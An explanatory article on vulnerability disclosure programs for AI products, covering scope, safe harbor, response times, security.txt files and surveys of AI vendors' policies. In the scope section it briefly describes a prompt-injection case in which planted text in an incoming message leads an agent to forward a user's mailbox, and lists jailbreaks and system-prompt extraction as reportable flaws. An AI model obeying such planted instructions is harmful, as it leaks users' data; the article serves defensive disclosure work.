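# Vulnerability disclosure programs for AI products: scope, safe harbor and response commitments

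## What is a vulnerability disclosure program, and what does a bare security contact leave out?

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a company's published offer to outsiders who find security weaknesses in its products. It sets out which systems they may test, where to send a report, what legal protection they have and how soon they can expect an answer. Software companies have run these programs for more than a decade, often through commercial platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect companies with independent security researchers. Among companies that sell AI products, some offer only an email address, and more than a third offer no channel for reports.

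A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for example by reading data or taking actions without authorization. AI products can also fail without a security breach, as when a chatbot insults a customer or invents a court case. The term "flaw" covers both vulnerabilities and these other failures. The finder is the outside person or organization that discovers and reports a flaw. The vendor is the company that sells or operates the product and receives the report. Vendors often buy access to the AI model in their product from another company, the model provider, which can complicate the repair.

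### One report, two companies

Suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant that answers questions about a business's own documents. A consultant working in one customer's account asks it for the payment terms in the Hartmann contract. She has the name wrong and the customer has no such contract, but the assistant still gives her a price, a date and a file name. The file seems to belong to a different customer.

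This could be a serious vulnerability, but it could also be nothing much, because language models make up plausible documents and there may be no Hartmann contract. To find out, she would have to ask again, change the wording, and perhaps try to open the file, each time deliberately trying to access a stranger's data.

A security contact is an email address or form, such as one listed at the bottom of a vendor's website, with no stated scope, protection or response commitment. A researcher who has found a possible flaw can learn from it where to write, but not whether she may test further. If she stops, her only evidence is one screenshot of an answer the model might have invented, but she has no permission to continue.

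She also can't tell whether the vendor might sue her. Many countries punish unauthorized access to computer systems; the main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, report an ethical objection to companies that encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities without properly authorizing the work. A vendor that publishes only an address is open to a milder form of the same objection, since it wants the reports but hasn't authorized the research behind them.

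She writes anyway. The vendor has stated no response time, so she cannot tell whether it is slow to reply or her message was lost. Somebody at the vendor has to triage the report, which means checking whether it is valid, how severe it is and who must act on it. An engineer has to look for a file of that name, then search the logs to see which documents the assistant retrieved. Repeating the consultant's question may not show whether the report is valid, because a model can answer differently the second time. If she left out the time of her session or the exact wording of her question, the engineer has to ask her for it.

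Handling reports by email gets harder as they pile up. The team behind curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions, considered email when choosing a reporting system. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, objected in *curl security moves again* (2026) that with several cases open at once, it is hard even to see how many still need attention. Email also gave the team no good way to publish reports that turned out to be wrong, or to take account of a finder's track record beyond keeping a list of banned people.

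Six weeks later the consultant has heard nothing. She thinks the vendor's other customers ought to know that their files may be leaking, but she doesn't know whether she may publish. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, the finder reports privately first and then agrees with the vendor on when to publish. So far she has only an address, and nobody there has replied to agree on a date. Keeping quiet could let the leak continue, but publishing would show attackers where to look.

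A second vendor has the same assistant with the same weakness, but runs a full program. Its policy page lists the assistant as open to testing and asks for reports of access to another customer's data. It asks finders to use two test accounts of their own, stop as soon as a stranger's data appears, and keep no copies. It also offers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows these rules. The consultant sets up two accounts, puts a harmless document in the first, and gets the assistant to quote it from the second, which shows that the leak is real without touching anyone else's files.

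The reporting form asks the consultant for her exact wording, the time and the account names. The vendor has committed to acknowledging reports within three working days and assessing them within ten, so if she has heard nothing by the fourth working day, she knows something has gone wrong. An engineer repeats her test and finds that the assistant's search index skips the permission check on shared folders. The vendor repairs the index, tells the customers whose files were exposed, and agrees on a date with the consultant, who then publishes her findings.

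CERT, a long-standing coordination center for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, organizes its guide to coordinated disclosure around much the same stages: reporting, validation and triage, remediation, publication, and getting people to install the fix. The last stage is mostly unnecessary for a hosted AI service because the vendor updates its own servers.

A policy page achieves none of this without people to carry it out. In the survey by Walshe and Simpson, one organization had put staff with no security skills on its triage team, and operators elsewhere described product teams that were reluctant to fix validly reported flaws. A conscientious engineer answering mail at a bare address can do better than that, but the consultant can't know whether such an engineer is there. She has to decide whether to test, and whether to contact the vendor at all, based on what it has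 published.

### Contact, program and bounty

Some vendors run a bug bounty, which is a disclosure program that also pays for valid reports. The boundaries between these arrangements are partly a matter of convention. The most useful convention for AI comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the first systematic study of how AI vendors' disclosure policies treat AI vulnerabilities. They classed a document as a bug bounty if it offers financial rewards, as a VDP if it describes the scope and the rules for submitting vulnerabilities, and as a security contact if it amounts to an email address or other channel with a few lines of text.

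These criteria are easy to apply, but they are also easy to meet. A document can qualify as a VDP without a safe harbor, a response time or any terms on publication, in which case the consultant would learn little beyond what she may test. A bounty doesn't have to be more complete than an unpaid program; it differs only in offering money. Walshe and Simpson make the same distinction, but note that unpaid programs may still send out T-shirts or make a one-off payment for an especially good report.

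A vendor can turn its bounty into a VDP by editing one paragraph. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments because of a flood of illegitimate AI-generated reports but kept accepting reports through the same HackerOne page, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. That change made its bounty a VDP by the criteria above.

### What AI vendors actually publish

Piao and colleagues took vendors from the product lists that Gartner, a technology market analyst, keeps for nine categories of AI product. After merging duplicates, they had 264 vendors, from frontier model providers to makers of coding assistants and data science platforms. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in security.txt files (small text files at a fixed place on a website that list where to report vulnerabilities), on the main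 bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 documents.

The other 96 vendors, 36% of the sample, had no public channel. About a quarter of them did have a security statement or a trust center, which is a public page about the company's security and compliance, written mainly for customers. The rest, 27% of all vendors, had neither a channel nor any public security information. Twenty-one vendors, or 8%, had only a contact. Around 16% ran a VDP and 40% ran a bug bounty. Ten of the bounties were private, open only to finders the vendor invites. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a few channels, but reasonably add that a finder would probably have missed them too.

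Disclosure channels are much more common among some kinds of AI vendor than others. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms, whose products may be harder for an attacker to reach. The study also compares the 64% of AI vendors that had some channel with 72% of the Fortune 100, but the 72% counts only bounties, so the gap looks smaller than it is. Only 40% of AI vendors offered bounties, and even that comparison is between companies of very different size and age.

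The team sorted the documents' text into 15 elements. They took 12 from earlier work by Walshe and Simpson, added contact channels and response commitments, and split legal clauses into two elements, the laws a finder must obey and safe harbor. The table shows the share of documents with each element, starting with the element that differs most between documents that mention AI and those that don't.

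| Element, in plain words | No mention of AI | Mentions AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for good-faith research | 18% | 67% |
| Systems the finder may test | 49% | 88% |
| Kinds of finding the vendor will not accept | 41% | 79% |
| Rules for how to test | 39% | 73% |
| Response commitment | 31% | 65% |
| Kinds of finding the vendor will accept | 42% | 56% |
| How the vendor sets rewards | 56% | 69% |
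| Systems that are off limits | 38% | 50% |
| Laws and regulations the finder must obey | 36% | 46% |
| Who may not take part | 28% | 38% |
| Forbidden actions | 51% | 60% |
| General statement of commitment to security | 92% | 100% |
| When and how the finder may publish | 50% | 56% |
| What a report should contain | 76% | 79% |
| Where to send it | 100% | 100% |

Coverage of the consultant's four questions is uneven. Policies that mention AI usually cover what a finder may test, about two-thirds address legal protection, and a similar share address response times. The two groups hardly differ on publication, with close to half of the documents in each giving no guidance. Only 6% of vendors had all 15 elements, and nearly 40% had fewer than six.

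The percentages measure how many policies include an element, not how useful it is. For example, a response commitment could be a fixed limit such as 90 days or a statement about replying as soon as possible. Of the policies without AI content that told finders to obey the law, three quarters didn't name a specific law.

The data in the table do not show that writing about AI makes a policy better. Of the 168 documents, 48 mention AI. The other 120 include all 21 bare contacts, which by definition have neither safe harbor nor a response time, but this explains little of the difference between the two groups. Without the contacts, the safe harbor figure for the group that doesn't mention AI would rise only from 18% to about 22%, and the figure for response commitments from 31% to about 38%.

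The kind of company probably matters far more. Of the model providers, 48% mention AI vulnerabilities, compared with 18% of the whole sample, and a quarter cover every element, compared with 6% of the whole sample. Such a company has lawyers, a security team and years of incoming reports, so it can write both a safe harbor clause and a paragraph on prompt injection (text planted in material an AI reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions). One need not have led to the other. Piao and colleagues describe the relationship in the opposite direction, saying that companies with more advanced documents were more likely to mention AI.

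A real test would require following the same companies over time to see whether the rest of each policy improved after it began to mention AI, compared with policies at similar companies that never mentioned it. The team collected archived versions only for the vendors that mention AI, and used them to track the AI-related edits.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. The policy for Cursor, a coding assistant, had nothing on them, yet the company had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. The consultant's leak would qualify under almost any policy that covers customer data. Policies vary much more in which AI flaws they name as in scope.

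### What programs bring in, and what they cost

Most research on costs and benefits concerns bounties for ordinary software, because platforms publish what companies pay. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne programs in the winter of 2018–19. The average program cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and brought in 156 valid reports, of which they estimated 13 would be critical. A year of the average program therefore cost less than hiring two additional software engineers in London, which they estimated at about $65,000 each.

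That is around $540 for each valid report, but the sum is essentially what companies paid to finders. It leaves out the time staff spend reading reports, reproducing them, arguing about severity and chasing colleagues for a fix. Staff time is nearly the whole cost of an unpaid program, so the study is of little use to a vendor budgeting for a VDP. The average is also only a rough guide to any single program, since the most active one in the sample cost almost $1 million a year.

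Sridhar and Ng (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different approach. They used a large private dataset and statistical methods meant to separate cause from coincidence, and found evidence that bounties are a cost-effective way for companies of all types to improve their security. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty services. The result still counts as evidence, but it would be more convincing if researchers without that connection replicated it.

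Across HackerOne programs, Walshe and Simpson found almost no relation between the average bounty and the number of reports. A better test came in July 2024, when Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after the raise, using 957 confirmed bugs from 487 finders. Google received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of about 37%, but the statistical evidence that the raise caused this increase was inconclusive. The change in high-value bugs was clearer. Experienced finders turned toward them, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined. The two studies are reasonably consistent if money mainly affects what skilled people choose to look for.

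Some benefits also don't show up in bug counts. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) presents an economic model in which a bounty helps a vendor because ethical finders reach severe vulnerabilities before criminals do, and because coordinated disclosure lets the vendor manage what becomes known while it works on the fix. The second benefit doesn't require payment, so by the model's logic a VDP should provide it too.

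Vendors can also learn from the reports. In their 2022 survey, Walshe and Simpson asked operators whether results from their program had changed the organization's security practices. Twenty-two of 38 said yes, including 9 of the 12 that ran only a bounty and 6 of the 16 that ran only a VDP. This is weak evidence that paying makes a company learn more, because Walshe and Simpson wrote to 950 organizations and received 39 complete responses, presumably from the more engaged ones, and organizations that pay may already take security more seriously.

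The same operators complained most about bad reports, including duplicates, pasted scanner output and trivial findings presented as emergencies. Before launch, one had wondered "could our systems and processes cope with an influx of disclosures". After launch, some narrowed their scope or stopped paying for minor findings. All of this predates the spread of AI tools that can write a convincing report in seconds. *From Reviewers' Lens*, a 2025 study of why bounty reviewers reject reports, describes submissions that look sound at first glance but contain fabricated evidence, so the reviewers it studied increasingly have to reproduce claims to check them.

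The curl project shows how quickly the burden of handling reports can change. From 2019 its bounty paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the earlier years somewhat more than 15% of submissions proved real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The volume of reports doubled again, but now the reports were good. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share back at around 15 to 16%, with signs of AI help in nearly every report. Later in the year, in *The pressure*, he described receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost all of his working time on them.

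The recovery was probably due at least partly to better tools, though Stenberg suspected that the bounty had attracted much of the junk. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable surge at other open-source projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails. Maintainers of dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, also told him they had seen the same shift toward many good AI-assisted reports. Bad reports are still a problem elsewhere, and on October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributed the decision to a growing mass of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid.

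The cautious way for a vendor to open a program is to start without paying for reports and to require evidence that an engineer can reproduce. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, offers some support for requiring such evidence. Reports in the study were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce and diagnose a problem, though AI-generated claims still needed checking.

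Figures for AI products are scarce, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to them. Google began paying for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. A little over a year later, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, counted more than 140 reports, about one in six of which led a product team to make a change. That rate is close to curl's in a good year, but it comes from one very large company writing about its own program.

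The older evidence should apply fairly well to a leak like the consultant's, because the harm is an ordinary breach of confidentiality and the repair is to add a missing permission check. The evidence is a weaker guide to flaws in the model itself. An engineer may need many attempts to reproduce such a flaw, there may be no single line of code to correct, and the repair may have to come from a model provider that the finder has never dealt with. None of the cost studies measured that work.

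## How does a finder discover where to report?

Many vulnerability reports never reach the AI companies that could act on them. In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published its *Exposure Report*, which looked for passwords, API keys and similar access codes that leading AI companies had left exposed on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except for a few with no presence on GitHub, and found leaks at 65% of the companies it covered. At one company, a token left in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to notify the companies either failed to reach them or got no response.

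Wiz didn't publish the number of attempts or separate undelivered messages from unanswered ones, so it is unclear how often the problem was finding an address. It did report that many companies had no official channel, which is consistent with Piao and colleagues finding none at 36% of AI vendors. Wiz sells security software, so it has a reason to make leaks sound alarming, but it has less reason to exaggerate how many of its messages got no response.

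A finder who can't see a reporting channel usually guesses an address. By an old convention, companies read security mail at an address that begins with "security@". For *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) surveyed the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2023. They wrote to the guessed "security@" address at 26 companies, and 12 of the messages bounced. They found a published address for the security team at ten others, and four of those teams completed the questionnaire. The samples are small and the messages were surveys, but vulnerability reports sent to the 12 failed addresses would have bounced too.

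Searching for a contact by hand takes time and can still fail. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, describes trying to contact 165 services using publicly available details, first by email, then by phone and web form. One service had a detailed disclosure form with a key for encrypting reports, but the key had expired nearly three years earlier.

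### The security.txt file

The usual solution is a security.txt file, which tells finders where to report. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defines the format. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical conventions in numbered documents called RFCs, and this one is informational rather than a formal internet standard.

The vendor puts the file at `/.well-known/security.txt` on its domain and serves it as plain text over an encrypted (HTTPS) connection. A finder, or a script checking thousands of sites, adds that path to the domain name and reads the result. The file must include two fields, Contact and Expires. Contact gives an email address, phone number or web form, and a vendor can list several in order of preference. Expires gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file, which should preferably be less than a year ahead.

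Suppose the second vendor in the Hartmann case, the one with a full program, uses the domain docuquery.example. Its file could look like this, with explanatory comments on the lines that begin with #:

```
# Use the form if you can. Email also works.
Contact: https://docuquery.example/security/report
Contact: mailto:security@docuquery.example

# Do not rely on this file after this date.
Expires: 2027-06-30T23:59:00Z

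# What you may test, safe harbor, response times.
Policy: https://docuquery.example/security/policy

# The places where we publish this file.
Canonical: https://docuquery.example/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://app.docuquery.example/.well-known/security.txt

# Our key, for encrypting emailed reports.
Encryption: https://docuquery.example/security/key.txt

# Finders we have thanked.
Acknowledgments: https://docuquery.example/security/thanks

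# We read reports in either language.
Preferred-Languages: en, de
```

Policy is the most useful optional field in a security.txt file because it links to the program's rules, which a contact address alone doesn't give the finder. The Encryption field has to link to a key because the format doesn't allow the key itself in the file. The order of the preferred languages doesn't indicate priority, and if the vendor lists none, finders may assume English.

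To guard against copies, the Canonical lines list the file's official addresses, and Foudil and Shafranovich advise against trusting a file fetched from any other address. They also recommend that vendors sign the file with OpenPGP, a widely used encryption and signature system, so that a finder can detect later changes. For example, a signature could reveal that an attacker who took over the website had replaced the contact with his own to collect vulnerability reports. But he could also replace the signature and the link to the key, so the finder has to confirm from another source that the key belongs to the vendor. For most small vendors, signing the file is probably less important than making sure someone reads the mailbox it lists.

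A file applies only to the exact domain where the finder fetched it, not to its subdomains. AI vendors often run a public website, a chat application and an API at three different subdomains, and each needs its own copy, so the example also lists the app's address. The file can also cover products, and the policy page is the place to list them.

Some AI vendors let customers build chatbots or web pages on a shared domain. A customer might be able to create a page at that domain's security.txt address and receive reports meant for the vendor, so Foudil and Shafranovich advise reserving the name.

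DNS Security TXT, a newer proposal, lets a company publish its security contact in the domain name system, the directory that computers consult to find a website. One record there can cover a whole domain, including its subdomains. *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* (2026), a progress report from the disclose.io project behind the proposal, reports only 181 domains using it in July 2026. The project recommends publishing both the DNS record and a security.txt file, and keeping them consistent.

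### What the file leaves open

Publishing a security.txt file doesn't give anyone permission to test. Foudil and Shafranovich anticipated that some finders would treat the file as an invitation and that some companies would treat its absence as a refusal, and they reject both readings. Permission has to come from the disclosure policy, or from a new field that someone may define later. The DNS records don't give permission either.

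A file with only the two compulsory lines therefore provides just a security contact in a standard format, and would have left the consultant no surer whether she could keep testing. In January 2025, eight of the 40 DAX companies had a file but no disclosure program that Neef and colleagues could find. One company in their survey had published the file first, as a quick measure, while it worked out how its departments would handle reports. That order seems sensible, provided the company then publishes a policy.

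The file is also a poor way to warn a company that someone has broken into its website, because the intruder may have changed the contact it lists. Foudil and Shafranovich designed it for reporting product vulnerabilities and don't recommend using it for break-ins.

They acknowledge one drawback: a public address in a predictable place makes it easier to send spam and unchecked scanner output. Curl's bad reports, which might make a vendor hesitate to publish an address, came in while curl was running a well-known bounty on HackerOne. People hoping for a reward will probably find such a program with or without a text file. The finder most likely to give up is someone like the consultant, who came across a problem by accident and has never reported one before.

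### Anthropic's file

A copy of a security.txt file can quickly go out of date. FireBounty (2023), a directory of disclosure policies, holds a copy of the file from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The copy gives an expiry date of December 31, 2025 and links to a report form on HackerOne.

Anthropic has since replaced both the form and the expiry date. In May 2026 it closed the HackerOne page for its unpaid disclosure program and posted a notice there sending finders to its bug bounty and a new form (Anthropic, 2026). By late June, Anthropic's own file linked to the new form and had an expiry date of December 31, 2026, so it is due for renewal this month. A finder who relied on the directory's copy would have seen the old form, though she could have told from the expired date that the copy was out of date.

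The current file is short and unsigned. It has no encryption key, though a vendor that takes reports through an HTTPS form doesn't need to offer one. Its Policy line links to Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers the systems in scope, the rules for testing and safe harbor, and commits Anthropic to acknowledging reports within three business days. The policy gives a separate mailbox for jailbreaks, but the version on HackerOne until May 2026 gave a different one. This sort of mismatch develops when a vendor keeps the same instructions in two places.

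Anthropic's file also has a small technical fault: the June copy came from the "www" version of the site, but the Canonical line lists only the version without "www". Under a strict reading of RFC 9116, a finder who fetched the file there shouldn't trust it. Few people would be that strict, and one more Canonical line would fix the fault. Together AI, which runs AI models for developers, has a similar mismatch between its API address and its main site. The Policy line in Together AI's file also points to the company's privacy page, so a finder has to look elsewhere for the testing rules, most likely on the HackerOne page in the Contact line.

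### Adoption and common errors

Only about one popular website in a hundred has a security.txt file. Findlay and Abdou crawled the top million domains in December 2021, when the format was still a draft, and found files on about 0.49% of them (*Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*). URIports, a website monitoring company, put the share at 0.7% in April 2024 (*Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes*) and 1.25% a year later (*Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption*, 2025). In the newest count, Helme found valid files on 9,927 of the 819,002 sites that responded, or about 1.2% (*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*).

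These studies report similar levels of adoption but different trends. URIports' count rose by more than 80% between its two reports. Helme's rose by about 10% in four years, which implies that he found around 9,000 files in 2022, well above the 6,816 that URIports found two years later. The two must be counting differently, so the URIports figures alone are not enough to conclude that adoption nearly doubled in a year.

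Large companies have adopted security.txt much faster. Neef and colleagues found it at 10 DAX companies in 2023 and 35 in 2025, and two of the eight companies that answered their survey mentioned legal compliance as a reason for having a disclosure process. Hardware makers appear to be further behind. The blogger hartwork checked 50 companies that use a particular software library in their devices and found no file at 39 (*Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025*, 2025). The year before, he had tried to email such companies about a security issue, and in at least one case he gave up looking for a contact. None of this data covers AI vendors separately.

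In URIports' 2025 count, only 44% of the files met the specification, up from 19% the year before. The rates for most individual errors moved by just a few points, so URIports may also have changed its test. The table shows the errors it found in 2025 and what each can mean for a finder.

| Error | Share in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 45% | The finder can't tell whether the contact is current |
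| Canonical line doesn't match the file's address | 26% | A careful finder won't trust the file |
| Expiry date too far ahead | 20% | An old contact can look current |
| Expiry date already past | 13% | The finder shouldn't use the file |
| Fields that aren't in the specification | 11% | Software ignores them |
| "Acknowledgements" for "Acknowledgments" | 10% | Software misses the link |
| Expiry date in the wrong format | 5% | Software can't read the date |
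| Wrong content type | 3.5% | Software may discard the file |

Another 11% of files had a digital signature, but URIports could match only half of those signatures to a key listed in the same file.

Some of this goes back to the format's early years. Findlay and Abdou counted 13 drafts between 2017 and 2021, several of them incompatible with one another, and found that most websites were following an outdated one. They suggested accepting regional spellings as alternative field names. The final specification kept only the American spelling, and a tenth of files still contain the wrong spelling.

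Most of the errors in the lower half of the table hardly matter to a person reading the file in a browser. Outdated contact details are much more serious, because a description of an unrepaired vulnerability could reach whoever now controls the address. Foudil and Shafranovich even say that having no file may be better than having a stale one. A vendor can avoid most of the trouble by assigning one person to renew the file each year and send a test report through every channel it lists.

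### Trust centers

A finder who doesn't know about security.txt will probably look for a page with "security" in the title, and at many software companies the first such page is the trust center. Before a business buys an AI product, its security staff usually want evidence that the vendor handles data properly, and the trust center saves both sides from repeating the same questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *Building a Comprehensive Trust Center* lists audit reports among a trust center's usual contents, including ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls.

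GitLab's *Trust Center Guide* (2024) describes how to direct questions from a trust center page. Prospective customers submit a request and wait for a representative, current customers contact their account manager, and GitLab staff use an internal chat channel. The guide gives outsiders no way to report a vulnerability, and some of the documents are available only under a non-disclosure agreement. This isn't a problem at GitLab because it has a separate disclosure policy that covers AI vulnerabilities.

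About a quarter of the vendors without a reporting channel in Piao and colleagues' sample had only a trust center or a security statement. The consultant could easily mistake a security page with a request button for the right place to report. She would describe the leak in the request form and perhaps reach a salesperson who doesn't know which engineer to tell. If she had signed the agreement to read the audit report, she might also worry later about whether it stopped her from publishing.

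To fix this, the vendor should put a visible link on the trust center to the disclosure policy and the reporting form, which anyone should be able to open without logging in or signing anything. If the vendor has no policy yet, it should at least give a contact address for the people who handle vulnerabilities. The Policy line in security.txt should link directly to the disclosure policy, because a finder sent to the trust center has to search again. The link on the trust center also lets prospective customers see how the vendor treats people who find faults in its product.

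### Code, models and apps

Many AI products have no website of their own. A developer may publish an agent framework or a connector only as code, in which case the equivalent of security.txt is a file called SECURITY.md. According to GitHub's *Adding a security policy to your repository*, developers can keep the file in a project's main folder or in one of two others, and GitHub then links to it when someone opens an issue (a public post about a bug or request). A company with many projects can write one default policy for all of them.

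GitHub suggests two parts for a SECURITY.md file, according to *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025). One lists the software versions that still receive security updates, and the other explains how to report a vulnerability and what happens after the project accepts or rejects a report. Maintainers most commonly prefer to receive reports by email (*Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain*, 2025). For an AI project, the list of versions should include model releases, since a finder may be testing an old model that nobody will fix.

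Many projects have no SECURITY.md file. In *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) read a random sample of 711 GitHub issues about SECURITY.md and found that 79.5% were requests to add one. Some of those people may have wanted the project to follow good practice. But anyone who had a vulnerability to report could not safely describe it in a public issue, so they could only ask for a private address and wait.

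GitHub also has a reporting feature, Security Advisories, where maintainers can work on a vulnerability and later publish it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes security tests of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It credits Security Advisories with making it practical to notify the makers of many servers. Small teams often build these servers, and a feature that comes with the repository is easier for them than running a mailbox and a form.

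A downloadable model usually has a page on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and the vendor can link to its policy in the description there. The finder should check that link before using it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious page that impersonated an OpenAI model, copied its whole description and recorded 244,000 downloads before the site disabled it. Whoever creates such a page could change the security contact as well as the files. It is safest for the model page to link to a policy on the vendor's own domain and for that policy to name the genuine model page.

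The nearest route for users of a chatbot or agent is often a report button in the product. Piao and colleagues identified eight vendors, including OpenAI, Dropbox and Canva, that accept reports of AI issues outside their formal programs, through in-app reporting, online forms or dedicated mailboxes. None of them pays for these reports. Unlike email, a report button lets the software automatically attach the conversation and the time, which an engineer might otherwise have to ask for.

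Piao and colleagues couldn't tell which department receives reports sent through these side channels, and suggest this as a topic for research. If the button leads to the team that collects ratings of answers, a report that the product leaked another customer's contract could sit for weeks among complaints about tone. The vendor can prevent this by adding a separate option for security problems that opens the form used on the policy page.

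A finder may not know whether to tell the vendor or the model provider, because the product often doesn't show which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either take all reports and forward the relevant ones, or name the AI services they depend on and point finders to those companies' policies. Forwarding is easier for the finder, who usually can't see where the fault lies. In the Hartmann case, the fault was in the vendor's own search index, and the model provider could have done nothing about it.

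## Which parts of an AI product and which flaws belong in scope?

The scope of a disclosure program covers the systems a finder may test and the kinds of flaw the vendor accepts reports about. Both are harder to define for an AI product than for an ordinary website. An AI assistant's answer can depend on a login system, a search index, another company's model and a set of connected tools. A weakness in any of them may look the same to the user.

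### The layers of an AI product

The table divides a product like the assistant in the Hartmann case into five layers. For this example, the vendor, DocuQuery, is assumed to have since added an agent, an AI system that can take actions such as reading a customer's mail and sending replies.

| Layer | What it includes | Example flaw | Who can usually repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and accounts | Login, billing, API keys | A password reset link opens any account | DocuQuery |
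| Model files and training pipeline | Model weights, training data, the software that loads them | A doctored model file runs an attacker's code when a server loads it | Whoever trains or hosts the model |
| Application and retrieval data | Search index, stored documents, conversation history | The index skips a permission check, so one customer sees another's contract | DocuQuery |
| Agents and their tools | Mail, calendar, browser and code tools that the AI can use | Text planted in an incoming message makes the agent forward the mailbox | DocuQuery, sometimes with the model provider |
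| Model behavior | What the model writes in answer to a request | The assistant invents a payment deadline | Mostly the model provider |

An ordinary disclosure policy already covers the contract leak and most flaws in the website. Model files are a newer case, but a file that runs hidden code is still malicious software. Vendors disagree mainly about whether agents and model behavior belong in scope.

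Some flaws involve more than one layer. When planted text makes the agent forward a mailbox, the model has followed a stranger's instructions, and the agent could send mail to any address. The model provider may never be able to fully stop the model from following planted text, but DocuQuery can still block this leak by requiring approval before the agent writes to a new address. The layers are therefore more useful for assigning repairs than for deciding which reports to accept.

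### Naming systems and naming flaws

Suppose DocuQuery adds "our chatbot" to its program's list of assets (the systems the program covers) and writes nothing else about AI. A finder gets the chatbot to show another customer's invoice, recite its system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), promise a discount that doesn't exist, and swear. She had permission to test the chatbot, but only the invoice leak is clearly something DocuQuery wants reported.

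Large vendors disagree on whether extracting a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems doesn't treat it as one. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its current AI program, accepted reports of this only when the extracted text contained sensitive information.

Many policies don't make clear which AI flaws they cover. Piao and colleagues identified 29 vendors, including Apple, Adobe and Nvidia, that include AI in an existing policy without separate guidance. Of these, 21 listed AI products in scope, but only 12 listed the kinds of AI vulnerability they accept. Four used terms as broad as "model safety issues".

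Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists the systems and vulnerabilities in scope under separate headings. The systems include every internet-facing system, application or website that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, which would cover the Claude website. The vulnerabilities include technical weaknesses such as misconfigurations. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and content issues with prompts and responses, so a rude answer from Claude would not be a valid finding.

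If a policy lists flaws but not systems, a finder may know that DocuQuery accepts reports of prompt injection but not whether that includes the support widget, which another company runs. Anthropic excludes third-party systems, even those under an Anthropic domain. Microsoft's bounty, by contrast, now covers all its products and even third-party code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*.

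"Out of scope" can mean that finders must not test something, that the vendor doesn't want reports about it, or only that the vendor won't pay for them. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding, belong under forbidden tests. Microsoft pays no bounty for offensive answers from Copilot, its AI assistant, but its *Copilot Bounty Program* still lets finders report them under the menu option "AI derived harm". A vendor that copies a bounty program's exclusions into an unpaid program could turn away reports that the bounty program's owner reads. DocuQuery should list forbidden tests and unwanted reports separately.

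### What vendors accept and exclude

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly accept or exclude each kind of AI flaw. The table shows nine of their 18 categories.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
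| Information disclosure through unexpected behavior | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are safer to use than the study's percentages, two of which differ between passages. The acceptance rate for harmful output appears as both 45% and 42%, and the rate for hallucination as both 17% and 14%. Calculating from the counts gives 45% for harmful output and 14% for hallucination.

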